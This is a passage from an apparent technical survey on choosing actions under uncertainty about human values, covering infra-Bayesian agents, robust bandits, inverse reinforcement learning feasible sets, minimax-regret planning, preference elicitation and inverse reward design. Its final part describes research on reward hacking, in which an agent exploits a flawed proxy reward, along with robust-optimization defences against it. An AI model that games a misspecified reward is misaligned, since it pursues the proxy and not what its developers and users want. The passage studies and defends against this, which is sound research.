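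Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working version. Each member of the agent's set is an affine measure, which consists of a probability distribution μ over histories, a scale λ and an offset b. It values a return function f, which gives each history a number, at

λ · E_μ[f] + b

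A credal set is the special case in which every λ is 1 and every b is 0. When the agent observes something, it keeps the part of μ that fits the observation and adds to b the return the policy would have earned in the branches the observation ruled out.

In the example of the form, suppose the assistant plans to take A whichever box is ticked, and then sees a tick in box 1. For each x, the offset is what A would have yielded after a tick in box 2, which is 50 − 45x. After the tick in box 1, A yields 5 + 45x and N yields 21. Adding the offset gives A a total of 55 for every x, and gives N a total of 71 − 45x, which falls to 30.5 when x is 0.9. The assistant therefore sticks with A. A low x makes A worse after a tick in box 1 but better after a tick in box 2, and the offset lets the assistant count both effects.

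The scale λ does something similar for predictions. A distribution that gave the observation a low probability keeps little weight on what happens next. Updating member by member loses this weighting, because it rescales each distribution so that its probabilities add up to 1 again. Aryal and colleagues rescale only the set as a whole, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. This consistency requires the agent's choice to depend on what it would have earned in situations that it knows did not happen, which some people will find hard to accept.

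### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

Aryal and colleagues tested their agent mainly on bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several "arms" and receives a random reward. In four two-armed bandits, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent when its set had a single member.

They then used two arms whose chances of paying 1 could change at every step, within 0.3–0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4–0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It falls short of the better arm by at most 0.3 per step, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always pulls arm 1. Each Bayesian baseline put all its probability on one corner of the allowed region, so some of them chose arm 1. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2, so the infra-Bayesian agent outperforms Bayesian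 agents with badly chosen priors, not Bayesian agents in general.

The "trap" experiment is more informative. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other does so with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the first arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world. Regret here is the expected reward lost relative to the best policy for the true world.

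| Chance that the world is risky | Agent | Agent's prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agents in the table always take the arm that currently looks best. Thompson sampling instead acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from the agent's current beliefs. With the wrong prior, it did hardly better, and its median regret was 595.2.

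Caution therefore helped greatly when the Bayesian agent was badly wrong, but lost a lot of reward when the world was mostly safe. An agent that takes the worse arm 99 times in a safe world has a regret of 39.6. The wrong prior was also extreme. The reported regrets imply that pulling the trapped arm loses 9.6 on average, whereas avoiding the better arm in a safe world loses 0.4. An agent that knew which arm gave rewards more often would avoid that arm if it assigned a risky world a probability above about 4%. So a Bayesian agent with an even prior would also have been cautious, but Aryal and colleagues did not include one.

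Another test used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a visible $1 behind. The agent left the $1 whenever the predictor was more than 55% accurate, which is the optimal policy. The agent was given the payoffs and the accuracy at the start, so the test did not involve learning. The implementation handles only small sets of hypotheses and only problems in which the state does not change.

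### When robust bandits are tractable

Planning against a set of environments can take far more computation than planning for one. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) studies when a learner can plan against a set efficiently. In a robust bandit, each hypothesis assigns each arm a credal set over outcomes, and the learner doesn't know which hypothesis is true. In every round, the learner picks an arm, an adversary picks any distribution from that arm's true credal set, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from that distribution. The learner's regret is measured against the best reward it could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices.

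Kosoy and Pathak prove that a polynomial-time learner exists when the arms and the outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and linear equations define the possible average outcomes for each arm (with a condition that keeps the solutions from only touching the edge of the ball). After T rounds, the learner's regret is at most about √T, ignoring logarithms and factors that don't depend on T. Ignoring the same factors, the bound for 10,000 rounds is about 100 in total, or 0.01 per round. No learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors.

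A simpler version of the algorithm, with regret of about T^(2/3), shows the main idea. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of the average outcomes it currently treats as possible. It picks the arm with the highest worst-case reward over the ellipsoid and plays it for a block of fixed length. If the average outcome observed in that block falls outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. Each enlargement adds so much volume that only a logarithmic number can occur, and in the other blocks the learner gets close to the best guaranteed reward. The √T version ends a block as soon as the observed average strays too far. The AI model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement, working from Kosoy and Pathak's notes.

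Small changes make the problem NP-hard, meaning no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle) instead of a ball, if the arms can form a general polytope, or if the equations can be slightly more complicated. Finding the best arm is then hard even for a learner that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is hard.

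Both papers cover uncertainty about the world, not about values. Aryal and colleagues give their agent the return function, and Kosoy and Pathak give their learner the reward function from the start. A developer could treat the person's utility function as a hidden fact about the environment, as in the form example, but would still have to put u1 and u2 on a common scale. The √T guarantee would not automatically carry over. Kosoy and Pathak's learner can calculate its reward from each outcome, but an assistant that is unsure between u1 and u2 might see that the person took the post abroad and still not know whether that was worth 100 or 10.

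## Inferring a set of rewards from behaviour and comparisons

In the job example, the assistant has known the functions u1 and u2 from the start. In practice, it would have to work out what a person values from what they do and which options they say they prefer. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced the problem in 2000 and noticed that a reward of zero for every outcome fits any behavior, because it makes every policy optimal. Many nontrivial reward functions usually fit too. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people can have different reasons for doing the same thing.

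### The feasible set

Instead of picking one of these reward functions, a system can keep the feasible set, which contains all of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each piece of feedback as a constraint on the true reward function. Write J(π, r) for the expected total reward of policy π under r. The main constraints are:

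- **Optimal demonstrator:** the person's policy has the highest J(π, r) of all policies.
- **Suboptimal demonstrator:** the person's policy falls short of the highest J(π, r) by at most a known amount t.
- **Pairwise comparison:** the preferred course of events has at least as much total reward under r as the other one.

The feasible set for several pieces of feedback is the overlap of their individual sets.

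Suppose that a job's reward is a·u1 + b·u2, where the weights a and b each lie between 0 and 1. Before any feedback, the feasible set is the whole square of possible weights. The person then takes the post abroad (A) when all five options are available, and later answers some questions:

| Feedback | Constraint on the weights | Share of the square that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Takes A, assumed optimal | 90a ≥ 80b | 56% |
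| Takes A, assumed within 10 points of the best | 90a + 10 ≥ 80b | 66% |
| Prefers B to C | 50b ≥ 40a | 60% |
| Prefers C to D | 5a + 10b ≥ 0 | 100% |
| Takes A (optimal) and prefers B to C | 0.8a ≤ b ≤ 1.125a | 16% |

Choosing A also implies that A is at least as good as C, D and N, but those constraints rule out no additional weights. Except for the constraint with a 10-point tolerance, every constraint here has a boundary line through the corner where both weights are zero. If a pair of weights satisfies these constraints, scaling both down by the same factor gives another pair that does. The person's choices therefore narrow down the ratio of the weights but not their size.

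Preferring C to D removes nothing from the set, because C is better under both u1 and u2, and repeating the comparison wouldn't help. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) reports a similar result in simulated layouts, measuring how much of a disk of reward weights remained after demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. Only a thin wedge of the disk remained in some layouts and a much larger region in others, depending on which differences between outcomes the layout exposed rather than on the amount of feedback. Imperfect demonstrations can also narrow the set, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses several demonstrators, all suboptimal.

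### Which ambiguities matter

A large feasible set does no harm if all its members lead to the same decision. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to test whether data are good enough for a given purpose. It groups together reward functions that could not be distinguished even with unlimited data. The data are good enough if the functions within each group give the same result for that purpose.

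Multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best in any environment, and neither does potential shaping. Potential shaping gives each situation s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. Along any path, the added terms cancel except for the starting situation's Φ. No policy can affect the starting situation, so the best policy stays the same.

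Demonstrations can't distinguish reward functions that differ only by potential shaping. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains why this holds for people who choose noisily. Their choices depend only on the differences in long-run value between the actions available in a situation, so shifting all of these values equally doesn't affect what they choose. A developer can add a convention that selects one function from each group of indistinguishable functions, but this adds no information about the person. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for people who choose this way in a fixed environment, the only ambiguities are potential shaping and changes to the rewards for cases that never occur, if rewards depend only on the situation and the action.

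Another ambiguity appears when rewards can also depend on an action's outcome. Suppose a person applies for a job with a 50% chance of success. A reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure averages 5, as does a reward of 0 for success and 10 for failure. Demonstrations in this environment can't distinguish the two functions, and either one works for planning there. If the chance of success rises to 90%, however, applying is worth 9 under the first function and 1 under the second.

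Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any target values, some reward function fits the original environment perfectly and gives those values in the new one, wherever the probabilities have changed. In the example, rewards of 123.75 for success and −113.75 for failure average 5 at even odds, but they make applying worth 100 at the new odds. Rewards of −126.25 and 136.25 also average 5 at even odds, but they make it worth −100 at the new ones. The result requires that rewards can depend on the next situation and be arbitrarily large. Limiting their size reduces the problem, but the first pair of functions in the example shows that it can remain.

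Comparisons can remove this ambiguity, because an assistant can ask whether the person would rather succeed or fail. Skalse and colleagues show that if the Bradley–Terry model describes the person's errors exactly, unlimited comparisons between parts of histories reveal the reward of everything that can happen. A person who never makes mistakes reveals less, because error-free answers only rank the options, which isn't enough to tell whether a coin flip between A and B beats C. The error rate also shows how far apart two options are. In the job example, picking A over B 60% of the time implies that 90a − 80b is about 0.41, which narrows the possible values of a and b to a line. But the value of this extra information depends on how accurate the noise model is, and Benavoli and colleagues' lemma showed that a torn person's inconsistency has a different pattern.

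### When nobody knows how rational the person is

Every constraint so far depends on an assumption about how people turn their values into choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask which constraints remain without such an assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

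For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. So even perfect knowledge of someone's behavior rules out no reward function. Someone who takes the post abroad may value a career and choose well, or may have the opposite values and always choose the worst option. Observing the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help, and neither do comparisons, because answering a question is also behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann include a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy the assistant follows, there is a reward function under which the policy's regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

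The obvious reply is that the absurd explanations are needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function, and find that simplicity favors the absurd explanations. A program for any correct explanation also yields the person's policy with little extra code, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Three useless explanations are hardly longer than that:

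- The person wants nothing and follows the policy regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever they do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Reversing both the planner and the reward function in a sensible explanation of someone's behaviour also adds almost nothing to the explanation's length, so we can't use simplicity to tell what people want from its opposite.

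Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible explanation needs a longer program because of the detail it would have to include. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. An account of human bias would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument also depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the right explanation is a single character.

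People often agree about what others want and when they are mistaken. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", not learned from observation alone, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. A developer has to build in such assumptions too, so the feasible set depends on them as much as on the data.

### Choosing with the worst case in mind

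Lazzati and Metelli assume the constraints are correct and ask how to use the resulting set. Most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function from the set and treat it as the true one, which gives no indication of how wrong the result might be. Lazzati and Metelli first specify the reward's application, which consists of a set of possible outputs x and a loss L(r, x), the harm from choosing x if r is the true reward function. For planning, x is a policy and the loss is its regret. For imitation, the loss is the gap between the imitator's expected reward and that of the policy it copies.

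The robust output has the smallest worst-case loss over the feasible set F, and the size of that loss is the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for the application:

I = min over x of [max over r in F of L(r, x)]

For planning, this is minimax regret over the feasible set of reward functions. Suppose the person took A, but the employer then withdrew the offer, so the assistant must choose among B, C, D and N. If the earlier choice was optimal, the largest possible losses are 40 for B, 14 for C, 29 for D and 20 for N. Without lotteries, the robust choice is C, and the uninformativeness is about 14. If the person has also said that they prefer B to C, B is the best remaining option for every feasible pair of weights, so the uninformativeness falls to 0 even though the assistant still doesn't know the weights.

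The number is in units of reward, so it depends on the limits a developer sets on the weights. If the weights could go up to 2, it would be 29 instead of 14.

A graded loss is less strict than the test by Skalse and colleagues, which fails whenever two functions in the set have different optimal policies. Suppose three actions have rewards of 1, 0 and 0 under one function and 0.9, 1 and 0 under the other. The best actions differ, but always taking the first loses at most 0.1. Lazzati and Metelli use this kind of example and suggest mixing the first two actions equally, but that loses 0.5 under the first function, so it can't be the robust policy. Taking the first action with probability 10/11 and the second otherwise lowers the worst loss to about 0.09.

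### Why the robust reward can lie outside the set

Sometimes a developer needs a reward function as the output, to train a system later. It seems natural to choose one from the feasible set, since the true function is in there. Lazzati and Metelli show that this can be a mistake. Take two candidate functions, again for three actions:

| Action | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
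| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A system trained on the first function takes action 1 and loses 1 if the second function is true, and a system trained on the second loses 1 if the first is true. A system trained on a function that ranks action 3 first loses only 0.5 in either case. But neither candidate ranks action 3 first, and no weighted average of them makes it the only best action, because one of the other two actions always scores at least 0.5. The robust function therefore lies outside the set, even if the set includes every weighted average of the candidates. Similarly, the hybrid job C had the lowest maximum regret of any single option, although no weighting of u1 and u2 ranked it first.

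How much the robust choice helps depends on the loss. When the loss behaves like an ordinary distance, the robust choice can at most halve the worst-case error of an arbitrary choice from F. For planning, the improvement can be unlimited. If F contains every reward function that makes the demonstrated policy optimal, it contains the zero reward, and a system trained on the zero reward might adopt the worst possible policy. Training on a reward function that makes the demonstrated policy the only optimal one incurs no loss, whichever function in F is true.

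### Rob-ReL

No single efficient algorithm solves the robust problem for all applications, so Lazzati and Metelli wrote Rob-ReL for a narrower task: estimating how strongly a person prefers one policy to another, measured by the difference in expected reward. Rob-ReL accepts three kinds of feedback, which are demonstrations with a known limit on how suboptimal they are, comparisons of single histories, and comparisons of whole policies, such as a person's judgment of which of two drivers is better.

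Rob-ReL searches the feasible set for the smallest possible difference m and the largest possible difference M. It returns the midpoint (m + M)/2, and the uninformativeness is half the range, (M − m)/2. Both searches are convex problems, so any local optimum is also a global one. At each step, the algorithm adjusts the reward function to lower the difference when searching for m, or raise it when searching for M, then increases the penalties on any constraints that the function violates. With enough data, the error is at most the uninformativeness plus a small margin, and the data and computation needed grow polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof assumes that some reward function satisfies every constraint with some slack.

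In the only experiment, a simulated person called Alice drives along a three-lane road with balls, squares and triangles on it, which she values at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The task is to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left (the true value is 0.39). Rob-ReL received six randomly generated pieces of feedback consistent with her values and found a range from −0.62 to 1.02. It returned 0.20 with an uninformativeness of 0.82. Its error was 0.19, whereas an arbitrary feasible reward function could have been off by as much as 1.64. But the range includes zero, so six pieces of feedback weren't enough to tell which policy Alice prefers. Lazzati and Metelli also gave the algorithm the exact policies and environment behavior, so the experiment illustrates the method without testing it on realistic data.

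### Gaps in the data

Whether a person's choice was optimal depends on what the alternatives would have led to, which a fixed set of recordings often doesn't show. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, prove that the feasible set is then impossible to learn, even from unlimited recordings of the same kind. They replace it with two sets that can be learned. The inner set contains the reward functions that fit the behavior whatever the unseen actions would have led to, and the outer set contains those that fit for at least one possibility. The true feasible set lies between them. When data are limited, their algorithm PIRLO estimates both sets so that this still holds with high probability. It can therefore sort any proposed reward function into "fits", "doesn't fit" or "can't tell".

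If the only recordings are of the demonstrator, every function in the inner set gives the demonstrator's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative in the same situation. This is because an unseen action might have led to the same future, and a higher immediate reward would then have made it the better choice. Suppose somebody turns down a well-paid job for a badly paid apprenticeship that leads to a better career. No function in the inner set can represent the apprenticeship as a sacrifice. Lazzati and colleagues call this "a bitter lesson", because it brings the method close to plain imitation. Recordings that show where the other actions lead can solve the problem.

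Large environments also make the feasible set hard to learn. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) prove that learning it can require observing the demonstrator in every possible situation, even when the reward is a simple linear function of known features. In their example, the reward can depend only on which of two actions the person takes. If the person always takes the first action, its reward could be anything from 0 to 1. If they take the second action in even one situation, only the zero reward makes all of their choices optimal. A single unobserved situation can therefore determine whether the set contains every reward in that range or only zero.

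Their alternative is to grade reward functions instead of accepting or rejecting them. A function's "noncompatibility" is the demonstrator's shortfall under it:

noncompatibility(r) = [highest J(π, r) over all policies] − J(π_E, r)

where π_E is the demonstrator's policy. Suppose that a person who could have a muffin, a cake or soup eats the muffin. A function that values these at 0.99, 1 and 0 has a noncompatibility of 0.01, and one that values them at 0, 1 and 0 has a noncompatibility of 1. Neither is in the feasible set for an optimal demonstrator, but the first is clearly closer to the person's behavior. A developer can accept every function below some threshold, and the feasible set is the special case with a threshold of 0. The algorithm CATY-IRL first explores the environment without a reward function. For any function that a developer proposes, it then estimates the best achievable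 total and the demonstrator's total, and subtracts. With linear features, the number of samples it needs doesn't depend on the number of situations.

Grading makes the set easier to learn but not smaller. A function that values the muffin at 0.99, the soup at 1 and the cake at 0 also has a noncompatibility of 0.01, because eating the muffin gives no evidence about the preference between cake and soup. The scale problem also returns, since dividing the bad function by 100 lowers its noncompatibility from 1 to 0.01.

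### When the model of the person is wrong

The most serious weakness of all these methods is that the feasible set may not contain the true reward function. Suppose the person's true weights are 0.5 for career and 0.8 for family, so B is worth 77, A 58 and C 57. The person hasn't heard of B and takes A, the best of the other options. An assistant that thinks they knew about B concludes that b is at most 1.125a. When a is 0.5, this limits b to 0.56, which excludes the true value of 0.8. The person later says, truthfully, that they prefer B to C, which is consistent with the assistant's set and narrows it further. When all five options are available again, the assistant recommends A with an uninformativeness of 0, although A is worth 19 points less to the person than B.

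No robust rule can prevent this, because each one covers only the worst case inside the set. Skalse and Abate describe earlier work showing that mistakes about which options a person had can be catastrophic for the inferred reward. They also list systematic ways in which people depart from the standard models. For instance, most algorithms assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral toward risk, but psychologists have found that both assumptions are often false. They doubt that anyone will ever have a completely accurate model of human choice, but one study they cite found that errors in the inferred reward shrink as the model improves.

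Contradictory answers can't reveal a wrong model by ruling out every reward function, because the zero reward satisfies all the constraints in the table. If the person hears about B and says that they prefer it to A, the assistant's set shrinks to the line where 90a = 80b, and every function on that line ranks A and B equally. The same thing happens with someone who is torn between career and family and picks A one day and B the next, so the method records that person as indifferent. A set that has shrunk to ties is therefore a warning sign that the model may be wrong.

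A developer can make weaker assumptions about the person, but Lazzati and Metelli point out a trade-off. Stricter assumptions lower the uninformativeness, which developers can measure, but may increase the error from a wrong model, which they can't. If the assistant had assumed only that the person's choice of A was within 20 points of the best, its set would have included the true weights. The assistant would still have recommended A, but with an uninformativeness of 20, which is more than the real loss of 19. With a tolerance of 10 points, it would have excluded the true weights again, and the person's two answers don't show which tolerance is right.

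## Planning with an uncertain reward, side effects and questions to the user

So far, the assistant in the job example has made a single choice. Most AI agents take many steps, and an early step can determine which later ones are possible. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applies minimax regret to such tasks. It describes a task as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in situation s. The agent knows everything except the rewards, and it knows only that these satisfy some linear inequalities, such as "this reward is between 2 and 7". The reward functions that satisfy the inequalities form a polytope, a region with flat sides and finitely many corners. Feasible sets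 inferred from comparisons or demonstrations can have this shape too.

### Minimax regret over many steps

Regan and Boutilier represent a policy by its visitation frequencies. The frequency f(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in situation s, with later times counting for less. If each year counts for 95% of the one before, and someone takes the hybrid job (C) and stays in it, the frequency for working in that job is 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20. If a year in the job is worth between 40 and 50 points, the total is between 800 and 1,000. In general, a policy's total reward is the sum of r(s, a)·f(s, a) over all situations and actions, written r·f.

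The frequencies for each situation have to add up to the probability of starting there plus the discounted number of arrivals from earlier steps. Any list of frequencies that satisfies these linear equations corresponds to a policy, which takes action a in situation s with probability f(s, a) divided by the total for s.

Regan and Boutilier then define minimax regret in three stages, where g is any alternative policy:

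- **Regret:** R(f, r) = max over g of (r·g − r·f)
- **Maximum regret:** MR(f) = max over r in the polytope of R(f, r)
- **Minimax regret:** MMR = min over f of MR(f)

This can be treated as a game in which the planner picks f, and an adversary then picks the reward function r and the alternative policy g that give f the highest regret. There are too many pairs of r and g to check them all, so the algorithm collects them one at a time. The "master problem" finds the f with the lowest maximum regret against the pairs collected so far. The "subproblem" then finds the pair, out of all possible pairs, that gives this f the highest regret. If that regret is no higher than the maximum found in the master problem, f is the answer. Otherwise, the algorithm adds the new pair to the collection and repeats both steps.

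In the job example, where the planner may use lotteries, this takes three rounds:

1. The collection is empty, so the planner can start anywhere, say with A (the post abroad). The adversary replies with u2 and B (part-time work at home), for a regret of 80.
2. The planner switches to B, which has no regret against that pair. The adversary replies with u1 and A, for a regret of 90.
3. Against both pairs, the best the planner can do is the earlier lottery that takes A with probability 9/17, for a regret of about 42. The adversary has no worse reply, so the algorithm stops.

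The master problem is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The subproblem is much harder because the adversary chooses a reward function and a policy together. Regan and Boutilier's exact version needs a yes-or-no variable for every combination of situation and action, so they could solve it only for small tasks. Letting these variables take fractional values made the subproblem much faster to solve, and the resulting estimates of minimax regret were off by well under 10% on average.

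The planner's side of the game is also hard if it may not randomize. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* that finding the best single deterministic policy for a finite list of possible tasks is NP-hard. They also consider preparing several policies and choosing among them once the true task is known, as a rescue team might do before it learns which roads are blocked. Across their test problems, adding a second policy reduced regret the most, often to nearly zero. Likewise, in the job example, an assistant that has to commit to one job has a worst-case regret of 50, but one that can prepare both A and B and choose after learning the person's values has none.

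### Why step-by-step planning fails

The usual way to solve a Markov decision process is dynamic programming, which finds the best action for each step, working backward from the last. Regan and Boutilier explain that this method doesn't work for regret because it lets the adversary choose a new reward function at every step.

Suppose the assistant must choose one job for this year and another for next year. The plan "A, then B" scores 110 under u1, where the best plan scores 200, and 100 under u2, where the best plan scores 180. Its regret is therefore 90 under u1 and 80 under u2, so its worst regret is 90. "C in both years" is worse, with a regret of 100 under either function. But a planner that works step by step adds up the worst regret for each year, which gives 80 + 90 = 170 for "A, then B" and 50 + 50 = 100 for "C in both years", so it picks C twice. A regret of 170 is impossible because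 u2 would have to be right this year and u1 next year.

Maximin avoids this problem if each reward has its own separate range, because the worst case is then the lowest value in each range. It has the same problem when one unknown affects several rewards, as in the two-year example. For regret, *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) presents a form of dynamic programming that is exact when the uncertainties in different parts of the task are independent. Otherwise, the planner has to trade accuracy against computing time.

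### Asking only the questions that matter

An agent can also reduce its regret by asking the user questions. Regan and Boutilier use yes-or-no questions of the form "Is r(s, a) at least b?", with b halfway between the current bounds on r(s, a), so either answer halves the range. Few people could answer such a question directly, but the agent can pose it as a choice between a certain outcome and a lottery.

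They compared two ways of choosing which reward to ask the user about. The first picks the reward with the widest range of possible values. The second multiplies each range by how often the current robust policy, or the adversary's alternative, takes the corresponding action, and picks the reward with the largest product, so it never asks about an action that neither policy takes.

They tested both methods on 20 random tasks with 10 situations and 5 actions each, so each task had 50 unknown rewards. With the second method, fewer than 100 questions on average reduced the maximum regret to zero, which proves that the policy is optimal, even though about 68% of the total length of the reward ranges remained. The widest-range method left only about 16% but reduced regret more slowly. Under the second method, most rewards got no questions and a few got up to eight each. Fewer than 50 questions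 were enough to find a nearly optimal policy, and the rest were used to prove that it was nearly optimal.

The other test involved a computing center that divides three units of resources between two servers as demand changes. It had 900 combinations of situation and action, and answering each question would require a server to run a computationally demanding simulation. After 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the combinations, regret was almost zero. When Regan and Boutilier used maximin to choose the policies and questions, the questions covered 68% of the combinations and the final policies were worse. The simulated users in both tests always answered correctly, so real people would probably need more questions.

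An agent can therefore leave much of its uncertainty about a person's values unresolved without making a worse choice, as long as the remaining reward functions agree on what to do. In the job example, let U again contain u1, u2 and all their weighted averages, and suppose that the time and trouble of a question lower the person's reward by 5 points. If the assistant doesn't ask, it picks C under minimax regret, with a worst regret of 50. If it asks whether the person would rather have A or B, the job the person names is the best of all five under every remaining function. The worst regret is then just the 5 points lost by asking, although the weight on career could still be anywhere in about half of its original range.

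The saving lasts only while the options stay the same. If the person says A and the employer then withdraws the offer, the best remaining choice is C, with a worst regret of about 8. This matters for rules that must last. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) wanted to learn how people weigh goals such as survival after a transplant, deaths on the waiting list and fairness. The available policies change with the supply of donors and with medical practice, so they asked about hypothetical outcomes and tried to learn each person's weights in full. This took about 40 comparisons per person. A policy optimized for the combined weights achieved 95% of the best score possible in hindsight, compared with 66% for current US policy. About 40 comparisons were enough because the method assumes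 that utility is a weighted sum of the goals. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that without such structure, the information needed can grow exponentially with the number of goals.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

An agent can only ask about things that somebody has thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) considers what an agent should do when its designer has overlooked something. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. She tests it only on maps with dirt and grass, but the robot later comes across lava. Her function wasn't designed to account for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive into the lava.

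Inverse reward design treats Alice's function as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that she probably wrote a function that leads to good behavior on the maps she had in mind. Let w be a possible list of true weights on features such as "grass" or "lava", and let φ̃ be the average amount of each feature that the robot meets on the training map when it follows the written function. The probability of w is then proportional to

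exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w) × P(w)

Here P(w) is the prior probability of w, β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards, and Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the functions she could have written. The training map has no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever she writes, and her choice leaves the weight on lava as uncertain as before. Computing Z(w) exactly would take too much computation, because it requires solving a planning problem for every function Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it, for example by treating the written function as a set of β demonstrations on the training map.

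The robot then draws a sample of weights from this distribution and picks the path with the best worst-case reward across the sample. Some of the sampled weights heavily penalize lava, so the robot goes around it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. The robot avoided the lava far more reliably than one that followed the written function literally. It also did better when the readings of two sensors that had always matched in training began to differ, because it headed for a target that both sensors detected. In a harder version, the robot had no "lava" feature and received only 50 numbers for each square. It still mostly avoided lava if Alice's reward was a linear function of those numbers, but did much worse if her reward depended on a classifier trained without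 examples of lava.

The method also makes the robot avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to solving this. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) likewise argues that fixing a reward function before the agent has learned about its environment is not optimal, and that the agent should be able to ask about outcomes it is unsure of.

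### Better than what?

The worst-case step in inverse reward design uses maximin, which requires the reward functions to share a zero point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several ways of setting it. One gives the robot's starting position a reward of zero under every sampled function, which makes the robot stay put when it is very unsure. Another gives zero to the average behavior on the training map. Using the average behavior worked best in Lavaland, probably because the test maps were similar to the training maps.

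In the job example, if we subtract the scores of N (doing nothing) from every option's scores, N scores 0 under both functions, while C scores 8 and −2. A and B each have a lowest score of −32, so maximin picks N. If we subtract C's scores instead, C scores 0 under both functions and N scores −8 and 2, so maximin picks C. The reference option always has a lowest score of 0, so maximin picks whatever reference the developer chose unless another option beats it under every function. This is another form of Truman Bewley's rule about the status quo.

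A recent method in this line makes the reference point explicit. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the developer has a written reward, called the proxy, and a reference policy that behaves acceptably. Their set contains every reward function whose correlation with the proxy is ρ in the situations that the reference policy visits. They rescale the proxy to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference policy. A policy's worst-case improvement on the reference is then

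ρ·S − √(1 − ρ²) · √(D − S²)

where S is the policy's average proxy reward and D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far its behavior has moved from that of the reference policy. The reference policy itself has a value of 0. Rearranging the formula shows that another policy has a positive value only if S is greater than √(1 − ρ²) · √D. S can never exceed √D, so when ρ is 0.4, a policy must get at least 92% of the largest gain possible for a change of that size. When ρ is 0.9, it needs only 44%. With a poor proxy, the agent therefore stays close to the reference unless almost every change it makes pays off in proxy reward.

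In five simulated tasks, including traffic control and pandemic response, this method had better worst-case results than an earlier one that penalizes distance from the reference policy, and its true reward was competitive. The method optimizes the worst case, so the first finding is less surprising than the second. Its guarantee does not limit how bad the true reward can be in situations that the reference policy never visits, so Liu and colleagues excluded trajectories that reached those situations from their worst-case scores and reported the frequency of such trajectories separately.

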